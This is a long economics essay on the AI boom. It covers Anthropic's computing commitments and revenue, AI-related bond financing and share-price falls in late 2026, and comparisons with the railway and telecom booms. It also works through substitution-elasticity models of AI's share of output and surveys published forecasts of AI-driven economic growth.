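By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. That is 11 times its October run rate of $81 billion. But the payments stretch to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026):

| Period | Commitments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
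|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 and later | 449.3 | about 30 |

The hardest years are 2028 to 2030, when Anthropic would have to take in an average of about $234 billion a year to keep its spending on computing at half its revenue. That is almost three times its October run rate, but Anthropic could reach it without continuing to triple its revenue. If revenue doubled by October 2027 and then grew by 30 percent a year, it would average about $250 billion from 2028 to 2030.

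If revenue instead stayed at $81 billion, the commitments would exceed it by almost $120 billion in total between late 2027 and the end of 2030, even before salaries. Anthropic would have some time to adjust. Tully reports that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it has since raised more by selling shares. But it couldn't simply cancel the commitments, because 70 percent of the largest computing contracts by value were non-cancellable in the October prospectus, and some require payment even for unused capacity.

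Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to several years of minimum spending, which would reduce the mismatch but also lower its prices.

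### Bonds and the Bank of England's warning

Cloud companies are borrowing on a similar scale. The Bank of England estimates that the five largest will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That would be about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It also equals about 40 percent of the five companies' planned capital expenditure. Their total debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion, and the Bank expects the industry to need more financing in 2027.

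Some of this financing doesn't appear on the companies' balance sheets. For example, a separate company may borrow to build a data center while a cloud company signs a long lease and guarantees part of the debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called such financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because AI companies are often one another's investors, suppliers and customers, so one company's trouble can quickly spread to others. A cloud company's loan may depend on an AI developer's promise to rent computing, and the developer may need new investors to keep that promise.

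The Bank also pointed out that higher interest rates were adding to the strain, and that AI investment might itself be pushing rates up. Under the break-even assumptions, raising the required return from 10 to 15 percent increases the revenue a data center needs by about 13 percent. A year's delay has a larger effect, but a higher required return applies to every new project at once.

### The fall in AI shares

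AI shares fell repeatedly in the last months of 2026. In October, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 2.58 percent in one day, its steepest fall since June. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) linked the drop to worries about the cost of AI infrastructure. A week later, disappointing results from large technology companies set off a worse fall. Alphabet's shares lost 13 percent on October 29, their worst day on record, according to Lang and Uberti's *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (2026). Growth in Google's search advertising had slowed, partly because of Google's own AI answers. Amazon reported that its free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) had plunged. On October 30, the Nasdaq fell more than 3.5 percent, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp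 Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026).

November's falls had more to do with politics. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq lost 5.5 percent on November 5, two days after elections in which voters overwhelmingly rejected data centers. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30 percent of the data center capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to a record. Later in November, the companies in the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week, Morningstar reports, before prices partly recovered.

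Share prices fall when investors expect lower profits or want a higher return for the risk, which can happen without people using AI less. The fall can still hurt AI companies, because they have to give up more of their ownership to raise the same amount of money. The political worries would also affect the measures of AI's share of the economy differently. If communities block new data centers, investment falls, but the owners of existing ones can charge more because computing capacity is scarcer.

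### Evidence that the loop still works

By Tully's account, Anthropic had adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, a margin of 10 percent. It generated $3.45 billion of free cash flow. Its official accounts show a loss of $80 billion, but most of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares. Adjusted operating income also leaves out what Anthropic pays its staff in shares, which is a real cost to the owners.

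Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It may have fallen to about $1.70 in the third quarter, based on revenue of $17 billion and Epoch AI's estimate of almost $10 billion of computing. These results make it hard to argue that AI developers lose money on everything they sell. They are weaker evidence about the whole industry, because Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity and cloud companies carry much of the risk of building that capacity.

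Demand has also been growing faster than supply, judging by Epoch AI's comparison of the tokens users request with the capacity to produce them. As long as chips are scarce, a new data center is unlikely to stand idle. But OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for a time in the autumn, so demand at current prices isn't unlimited for every developer. A shortage in 2026 also doesn't guarantee customers for the data centers that open in 2028.

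Investors are still willing to fund at least one leading developer. Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the final price was about $83 and that the shares closed 17 percent higher on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. Smaller companies with more debt, such as CoreWeave, may find it much harder to raise money.

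### What happened after the railway and telecommunications booms

The AI boom is now about as large as several earlier investment booms were at their peaks. The asset manager Vanguard compares how much each boom raised investment as a share of GDP. AI had added about 1.1 percentage points three to four years into its boom, compared with peaks of about 1.3 points for railroads near year five and 1.2 points for telecommunications between years five and six. This doesn't show that AI is about to peak, because investment booms can grow much larger. British railway investment reached about 7 percent of GDP in the 1840s.

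Railways and the internet changed the economy, but many of their investors lost money. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how American railroad companies borrowed heavily to build new lines in the nineteenth century. When they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted, many went bankrupt and brought down a major bank, and the financial panic of 1873 followed. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers needed at the time.

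The figures below are approximate. British railway statistics from the 1840s are less reliable than modern ones. The American investment figures cover telephone, cable and wireless companies, a narrower group than the 1.5 percent estimate used by Wachter and Wachter covers.

| | At the peak of investment | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 1850 |
| Investment as a share of GDP | 7% | Under 3% |
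| Passenger journeys | 48 million | 67 million |
| US telecommunications | 2000 | 2003 |
| Investment as a share of GDP | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| American adults who used the internet | 52% | 61% |

In both cases, investment lost more than half its share of GDP within three years while use rose. Internet traffic grew even faster than the number of users, roughly doubling every year. The tracks and cables were already built, and their owners could keep selling the service for little more than it cost to run.

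Sales followed a less regular pattern. British railways' receipts rose by roughly half between 1847 and 1850, partly because lines begun during the boom were still opening. After the dot-com crash, US internet advertising revenue fell from $8.1 billion in 2000 to $6.0 billion in 2002 and passed its old peak only in 2004, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group. Americans were spending more time online, but many of the advertisers had been start-ups that depended on investors' money.

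Similar falls would affect the floor claim differently for each measure of AI. If AI investment fell as far as telecommunications investment did, its share of GDP would drop to about 43 percent of its peak. That would be below the 2026 level unless the share had first grown to at least 2.3 times that level. On current forecasts, the five largest companies' spending as a share of GDP will rise only about 1.4-fold in 2027, so the floor claim for investment would fail if a bust of that size came in 2028.

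A 26 percent fall over two years, like the one in internet advertising, would cut OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue from $131 billion to about $97 billion. If nominal GDP grows by 5 percent a year, that would be about the same share of the economy in 2028 as their full-year revenue in 2026, which will be about $88 billion. If the fall came after another year of fast growth, their share could still be well above its 2026 level.

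Use of AI would probably keep rising even if investment fell. Companies bought about 62 percent of the world's mid-2026 AI computing power in the preceding year, when the total grew 2.6-fold. If they bought only half as much the next year, they would still add about 31 percent to the total, and few existing chips would be old enough to retire. But AI chips last only years, so a long halt in investment would eventually shrink the supply of computing. Railway passengers never experienced a similar decline because tracks last for decades.

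## How AI capability turns into output across the economy

AI models can improve greatly while the economy grows only a little, and AI's share of spending can fall as the models get better. Most products require many tasks, so faster progress on some of them helps only as far as the others keep up. AI's share depends mainly on how readily firms and customers replace other work with AI, and on how quickly AI takes on work that people do now. Programmers took up AI early, and those who adopted the newest tools record almost three times as many code changes as before but release only about 30 percent more finished software.

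### A worked example with two inputs

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative prices change. If AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other work, and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more AI relative to other work, the elasticity is 0.5. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, such as flour and ovens, since cheap flour doesn't let a bakery do without ovens. Those with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, such as robotaxis and taxis with drivers.

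Economists often use this production function, in which the elasticity σ stays constant:

Y = (a × X^r + (1 − a) × H^r)^(1 ÷ r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is total output, X is the output of the tasks that AI performs, and H is the output of all other tasks. If X and H both equal 1 at the start, a is AI's starting share of spending. This example sets a at 20 percent, far above the actual figure of about 1 percent, to make the effects easy to see. X then rises tenfold while H stays at 1.

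With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so

Y = 1 ÷ (0.2 ÷ 10 + 0.8) = 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22

Total output rises by 22 percent. In a competitive market, AI's new share of spending is its term inside the brackets divided by the sum of both terms. That is 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or 2.4 percent. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so

Y = (0.2 × √10 + 0.8)² = 1.43² = 2.05

Output roughly doubles, and AI's share rises to 0.63 ÷ 1.43, or 44 percent.

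| Elasticity | Output multiplied by | AI's share of spending afterward | Output multiplied by, if AI output were unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.08 | under 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 2.4% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 20% | no limit |
| 2 | 2.05 | 44% | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, AI's share falls because customers take ten times as much AI output only if its relative price drops 100-fold. Their spending on AI-performed tasks falls from 25 cents to 2.5 cents for every dollar they spend on other work. Most of the benefit goes to the people who do the other work, whose combined income rises by 49 percent. At an elasticity of 2, a relative price cut of about two-thirds is enough to sell the extra output, and spending on AI-performed tasks rises from 25 cents to 79 cents for every dollar spent on other work.

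### When workers move and AI takes on new tasks

The example assumes that nobody changes jobs. Suppose instead that the tenfold gain comes from better technology, and that workers and equipment can move freely between AI-performed tasks and other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, many of them leave the AI-performed tasks because fewer are needed there. Output rises by 34 percent instead of 22, and AI's share falls to 7 percent instead of 2.4. With an elasticity of 2, they move toward AI, output rises 2.8-fold, and AI's share reaches 71 percent. The real economy probably lies between these two cases of free movement and none, because programmers can retrain for other jobs, such as nursing, but chips can't be converted to such different uses.

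Extending AI to new tasks matters even more. In the next table, the elasticity is still 0.5 and still nobody moves, but AI performs a larger share of the economy's work. In each row, AI multiplies the output of the tasks it performs by ten and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Tasks AI performs, as a share of original spending | Output multiplied by | AI's share of spending afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 2% |
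| 40% | 1.6 | 6% |
| 60% | 2.2 | 13% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 29% |
| 95% | 6.9 | 66% |
| 100% | 10 | 100% |

When tasks are complements, AI's share falls as AI gets better at its existing tasks and rises as it takes on new ones. AI's share has been rising. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the quantity of AI services in 2025 was 38.5 times that of 2024, while their price fell by 94 percent. If nothing else had changed, this would imply an elasticity of about 1.3. But AI also gained users and became able to do new kinds of work, so the true elasticity could be well below 1. In that case, falling prices would cast doubt on the floor claim if AI stopped taking on new tasks.

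### The weak-links argument

Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that the economy is like a chain, only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although most other parts worked. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea to software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Even an infinite amount of software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer, because they would still need just as much food, housing and medical care.

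The two-input formula gives the same answer with an elasticity of 0.5, since 1 ÷ 0.98 is about 1.02. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* applies this rule to all cognitive work, which it estimates at 30 percent or more of GDP. Fully automating a 30 percent share would raise output by at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 43 percent, unless AI also made the rest of the economy more productive, for example by inventing better machines.

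Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model in which either people or machines can do each task, but the tasks are complements. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most studies find that the elasticity between labor and capital (machines, buildings and software) is below 1, with estimates from about 0.3 to 0.7. The estimates reflect firms automating more tasks when wages rise, which makes labor and capital look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks.

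The history of computers fits an elasticity below 1. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near that much more productive. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and then fell to 3.0 percent. Computing power kept growing very fast, but its price fell faster than its use grew. Better models alone may therefore not raise AI's share. The history of computers is weaker evidence about AI that can take over most office work, which earlier computers never could.

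Jones also points to radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more. They do much more than read scans, so if AI makes reading scans cheaper, the rest of their work can become more valuable. If AI did every task in the job, as a self-driving car does for a taxi driver, radiologists' pay would fall.

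### The reply that AI keeps taking on new tasks

A weak link limits output only while people still have to do the task. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about rapid growth, points out that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. In the table above, raising the share of tasks automated from 80 to 100 percent almost triples output, a larger increase than from automating the first 60 percent.

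History gives this reply some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. But they calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in US business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain came from handing more tasks to fast-improving machines. The 87 percent figure is uncertain because they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call heroic.

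Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that their model understates how quickly people will remove bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas make all tasks more productive, but inventors have the strongest incentive to work on the bottlenecks. AI could also provide digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, which would ease the shortage of human labor. Coey doesn't build a model with these features, so it's unclear how much difference they would make.

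*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which the bottlenecks shrink. AI learns each task from data generated when people or machines perform it. When tasks are complements, the economy puts more resources into the scarce ones, which also generates data for automating them. Complementarity therefore limits output at first but speeds up the automation that removes the limit. In the basic version of the model, the economy eventually automates almost all tasks, but the share left to people declines more and more slowly. When the economy can also accumulate capital, output grows explosively.

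The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed. Windows on Theory considers a case in which the share of tasks that AI can't do halves every six months, which would take AI from half of an industry's tasks to 97 percent in two years. The post calls this scenario extremely aggressive because the scenario ignores the time firms need to adopt new tools, and notes that past automation took over at most a few percent of tasks a year. If AI instead automated 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the same change would take 54 years.

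Jones accepts that the effects could eventually be very large, but doesn't expect them until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much sooner. The claim that AI's share will rise steeply is easier to defend than either view of growth, because that share is tiny to begin with. AI's share of the economy's work could grow tenfold while people still did most tasks.

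### Why new technologies take time to raise output

Even when AI can do a task, firms may have to change how they work before it helps much. When factories first switched to electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came later, after owners rebuilt their factories with a small motor on each machine and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found computers raised productivity only where firms also reorganized work, taught new skills and let employees make more decisions.

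*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) offers one explanation for the delay. Handing work from a person to an AI and back takes effort, so automation is most worthwhile when AI can do several consecutive steps. Suppose a report takes five steps of one hour each, and every handover to AI requires half an hour of instructions and checking. If AI can do only steps two and four, it replaces two hours of work but needs two handovers, which saves one hour overall. If it can also do step three, one handover covers all three steps and the saving rises to two and a half hours. Small gains in ability can therefore have little effect for years before another small gain has a large one.

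Reorganization can also make productivity look worse at first. Employees spend time learning new tools and redesigning their work. The statistics count that time as a cost but mostly don't count the resulting know-how as an investment. Economists call the dip and later rise in measured productivity the productivity J-curve. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, recalls the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth picked up about a decade later.

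Estimates of these delays vary with the dates people choose. Jones says electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years, while *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives 40 years for electrification and 20 for computers. Regulation can add to the delay. A hospital that wants AI to read scans faces medical device rules, malpractice liability and insurers' payment codes. If AI makes manufacturing and software cheaper but barely affects health care and education, a growing share of spending will go to the slower sectors. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it works like the low-elasticity case in the example.

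### Evidence that AI is spreading faster

People can use AI on computers and phones they already own, whereas electricity needed new wires and motors. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* finds that, measured from each technology's first mass-market product, workers took up generative AI faster than the personal computer, and its overall use grew faster than that of the PC or the internet. In a survey tracked by Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62 percent of people used generative AI at work or in their personal lives by May 2026.

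Large firms are also adopting AI quickly. The share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October, according to Census Bureau data charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Both figures are based on the broader question the bureau adopted in November 2025, which covers AI used in any business function rather than only in producing goods or services. Comparing them with earlier figures would exaggerate the growth.

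AI Frontiers suggests that AI could also speed up its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a firm's systems or by preparing documents for regulators. Levanon argues in *Economic Outlook* that AI has raised what the economy could produce much faster than firms can absorb, leaving a large gap between potential and actual output. Firms that use AI well can take workers and customers from those that don't, so output can rise even if many managers never reorganize their firms. Messer, who runs an AI company and so has an interest in optimism, guesses that the gains will show up in productivity statistics within five to eight years.

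Surveys of how much people use AI are less impressive. Only about a quarter of the users in the Stanford figures use it every day. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half use it in only 40 percent of occupations. It also finds that at least half of the people who do a given job task use AI for it in fewer than 3 percent of tasks. In late 2024, workers reported time savings equal to 1.4 percent of all work hours. Poleg, who tracks the same survey series, describes the hours saved as still small and rising slowly in mid-2026. Workers may also not use the time they save to produce more.

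Few firms had seen large effects by early 2026. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a Census Bureau survey in which 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. These results could mean that AI has spread widely but firms have not yet reorganized around it, or that its benefits are only modest, so the surveys alone don't show how much growth is still to come.

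### From code to finished software

Programming shows most clearly how gains on one task pass through to a finished product, because software tools record each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It estimates the combined effect of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

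| Stage | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. At each stage, someone has to check the code, fit it together with other work and decide whether to include it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort put into the next. If code accounted for half the value of the next stage, even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26 percent without more effort. A tool that helps near the end of the process can therefore increase finished output more than one that writes code much faster.

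The gains shrank further when the software reached users. Most of four large app marketplaces were adding apps faster, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need more time to discover them. The data are consistent with both explanations.

The developers chose when to adopt AI, so comparing them with other developers could be misleading. Many developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. This avoids hidden AI use, but anything else that changed between the two years could affect the result. They found no sign that adopters were pulling ahead before they adopted AI, which makes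 the comparison more credible. The number of releases is a poor measure of quality, since a release with twenty useful features counts the same as one with a single bug fix. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. The drop from 180 to 30 percent is good evidence of bottlenecks, but it doesn't prove that the value of software rose by only 30 percent.

He and colleagues studied a single company in more detail, using records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. It took ten months to get close to the target, and the gains went mostly to heavy users of AI. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in newer codebases but by only about 12 percent in old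 ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

Only part of the doubling was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adoption, using coworkers whose AI use had not changed to remove company-wide trends. In their main estimate, they attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, about half of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. Stricter methods give only 14 to 18 percent, though these probably understate gains that grow with use. The company didn't assign the tools at random, so developers who were about to become more productive anyway may have adopted them more eagerly. It also paid for AI tools without usage limits, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

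The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But code review became a bottleneck. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, although problems in code can take years to appear. The study can show that AI helped these developers produce more code, but not whether customers got a better product or the company earned more.

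Randomized experiments are better at isolating cause and effect, but most cover short, separate tasks. The experiments cited by He and colleagues found that AI made developers 21 to 56 percent faster, while the largest field study of experienced open-source developers found that they were 19 percent slower with AI. These experiments don't show what happens after a whole company has used AI for a year.

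At this company, spending on AI grew far faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Part of the increase in spending replaced spending on an earlier tool. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, $856 is almost 6 percent of that. AI's share of costs in a line of work can therefore rise steeply long before anyone can measure a comparable gain in the final product.

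### Value that GDP leaves out

AI can also make people better off in ways that GDP barely records. Messer argues that millions of people who could never get help from a doctor, lawyer or tutor can now ask a language model. GDP counts what they pay for this help, but not the consumer surplus, which is the value they get from it beyond the price.

Suppose someone would pay $100 for their first piece of legal advice in a year, $90 for the second, and so on down to $10 for the tenth. At a price of $100, they buy one. If AI provides equally good advice for $10, they buy ten and again spend $100. The advice is now worth $550 to them, so they gain $450 of consumer surplus. Inflation-adjusted GDP would capture part of this gain if statisticians treated the AI as the same service at a lower price. They usually treat a lawyer and a chatbot as different products, so much of the gain goes unrecorded.

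If the advice is free, measured spending falls by the whole $100. The lawyer may then do other work that adds to GDP, but when free services replace paid ones, GDP growth can understate how much people's lives improve.

Consumer surplus from AI is no reason to raise AI's share of GDP, however, because other goods, such as water and antibiotics, are also worth far more than people pay for them. Counting surplus only for AI would inflate its share. More output also doesn't guarantee more surplus. Demirer and colleagues considered whether the new apps might serve people with unusual tastes, which could raise surplus without raising total use, but found little support for this because so many of the apps had hardly any users.

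Windows on Theory expects GDP to miss many of AI's effects but thinks a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would still show up in it. Unmeasured value can help explain why the statistics show smaller gains than users perceive. But it would be a weak explanation if measured output stayed on its old trend for decades while AI supposedly transformed most work.

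## Why forecasts of AI-driven growth differ so widely

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth range from less than 0.1 to about 30 percentage points. The low forecasts multiply the amount of work that AI can already do by the money it saves. The high ones assume that AI will take over most work and that its owners will keep reinvesting the proceeds in more AI. Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve, but those who expected better computers to bring much faster economic growth have so far been wrong.

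The economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 forecasts from 2023 to 2025. They come from economists such as Daron Acemoglu, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh; banks and official bodies such as Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD; and research groups such as the Penn Wharton Budget Model and Epoch AI. The table's last column shows how large GDP would be after ten years at each rate, assuming it would grow 2 percent a year without AI.

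| Forecast | Date | Extra yearly growth, as listed (percentage points) | GDP after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | 0.07 | 1.23 |
| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | 0.15 | 1.24 |
| IMF | April 2025 | 0.2 | 1.24 |
| OECD | June 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 1.27 to 1.38 |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | 18 | 5.2 |
| Epoch AI | March 2025 | 30 | 13.8 |

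The list mixes several measures. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, Goldman's is for output per hour, and the IMF's covers only Europe. The 18 and 30 percent figures are total growth rates, and the last column is based on that reading, so AI's own contribution is about 16 and 27 percentage points, respectively. Even after these corrections, the highest forecast is almost 400 times the lowest.

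### One model with three results

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gets both small and enormous effects from a single model. The results depend mainly on three inputs: the share of work tasks that AI can affect, how much of that work people do with AI, and how much more productive AI makes it.

| | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those done with AI | Productivity on them multiplied by | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
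|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 1.35 to 1.57 | – |
| Modest scenario | 20% | 20% | 1.35 | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial scenario | 30% | 40% | 1.57 | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme scenario | 50% | 60% | 2.23 | 32% higher |

Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the first input rises 2.5-fold, the second threefold and the third 2.7-fold on the model's logarithmic scale. Multiplied together, these increases make the effect on GDP 20 times as large. Moderate disagreements about each input can therefore lead to very different growth forecasts.

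By these estimates, people did about 1.4 percent of all work tasks with AI in mid-2026 (14 percent × 10 percent). That share would have to grow 1.35-fold a year to reach the modest scenario's 4 percent by the start of 2030, and 2.4-fold a year to reach the extreme scenario's 30 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was growing 2.1- to 2.4-fold a year in the autumn of 2026. Revenue is a rough guide to the number of tasks, but if the number of tasks grew at that pace, AI use would end up closer to the extreme scenario than to the modest one.

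Most of the effect comes after 2027, so by 2030 GDP in the extreme scenario is growing by 15 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults about the inputs, and the median answers implied roughly the substantial scenario. The model leaves out advances in robotics. Physical tasks still hold research back in the model, so AI speeds it up only slightly and can't produce the runaway growth found in some other models.

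### Adding up tasks

Acemoglu's estimate relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, overall productivity rises by the percentage saved times that part's share of GDP. As Cunningham summarizes the calculation, AI could affect 20 percent of American work, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of that within ten years. Together these make 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI would save 27 percent of the labor cost of each one. The published total implies that labor makes up about 57 percent of the cost of these tasks, so

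0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

Total factor productivity would rise by 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments behind the 27 percent covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or hiring the right candidate, depend on context and have no simple measure of success. Allowing for these harder tasks lowered his ten-year estimate to less than 0.53 percent.

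The calculation is now mainly of historical interest, because some of its inputs are more out of date than others. The 20 percent comes from ratings, first published in 2023, of how much of each task a language model could do. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, the source of the Penn Wharton forecast, Arnon got 40 percent from the same ratings, so the increase doesn't reflect any improvement in AI. Acemoglu counted only tasks that AI could do at least 90 percent of. Arnon also counted tasks that it could do 50 to 90 percent of, and gave more weight to tasks just short of full automation.

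The 23 percent has probably changed most, because it comes from a study of computer vision and depends on what those systems cost at the time. The cost of a given level of AI performance has since fallen by a large factor. The 27 percent has changed least, as the productivity gains that Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026 are equivalent to savings of 26 to 36 percent.

Arnon starts from the same 23 percent and assumes that the savings will grow from 25 to 40 percent over several decades and that firms will adopt AI about as fast as they adopted earlier digital technologies. Under these assumptions, output is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. AI's contribution to growth peaks at about 0.2 points a year in the early 2030s, then fades as fewer firms are left to adopt it.

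Putting larger numbers into Acemoglu's formula shows how much the result can change:

| Work AI could affect | Share profitable to automate | Labor cost saved | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 50% | 27% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 4.6% |
| 60% | 80% | 50% | 13.7% |

Even the last row adds only about 1.3 points a year. If AI did all work at no cost, the formula would give a one-time gain of 57 percent, because it leaves out new inventions and the extra machines that a richer economy could build. Hulten's theorem also holds only for small changes. The method is reasonable for a technology that helps with some tasks, but it would give a low estimate even if AI were about to take over most work.

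The AI industry could grow even if a low forecast of economic growth is correct. In Acemoglu's calculation, the labor that AI could profitably affect costs about 2.6 percent of GDP (4.6 percent × 0.57). If AI replaced all those workers and firms saved 27 percent of that cost, up to 1.9 percent of GDP would go to AI and its suppliers. That is about twice AI's share in 2026, while productivity would rise by only 0.7 percent. In practice, workers would keep much of the 1.9 percent, because AI often helps people with a task without taking it over. This forecast is compatible with the floor claim but not with a tenfold rise in AI's share.

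### Automating everything

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing they require, and assume that AI can do every task below a steadily rising level. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, people always have work that AI can't do. If there is a limit, AI reaches it after 20 years in their main scenario and after five in a faster one.

Once machines can do everything, a shortage of workers no longer limits output. A simplified version of the model gives

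growth rate = (yearly output per dollar of machines × share of output reinvested) − share of machines that wears out

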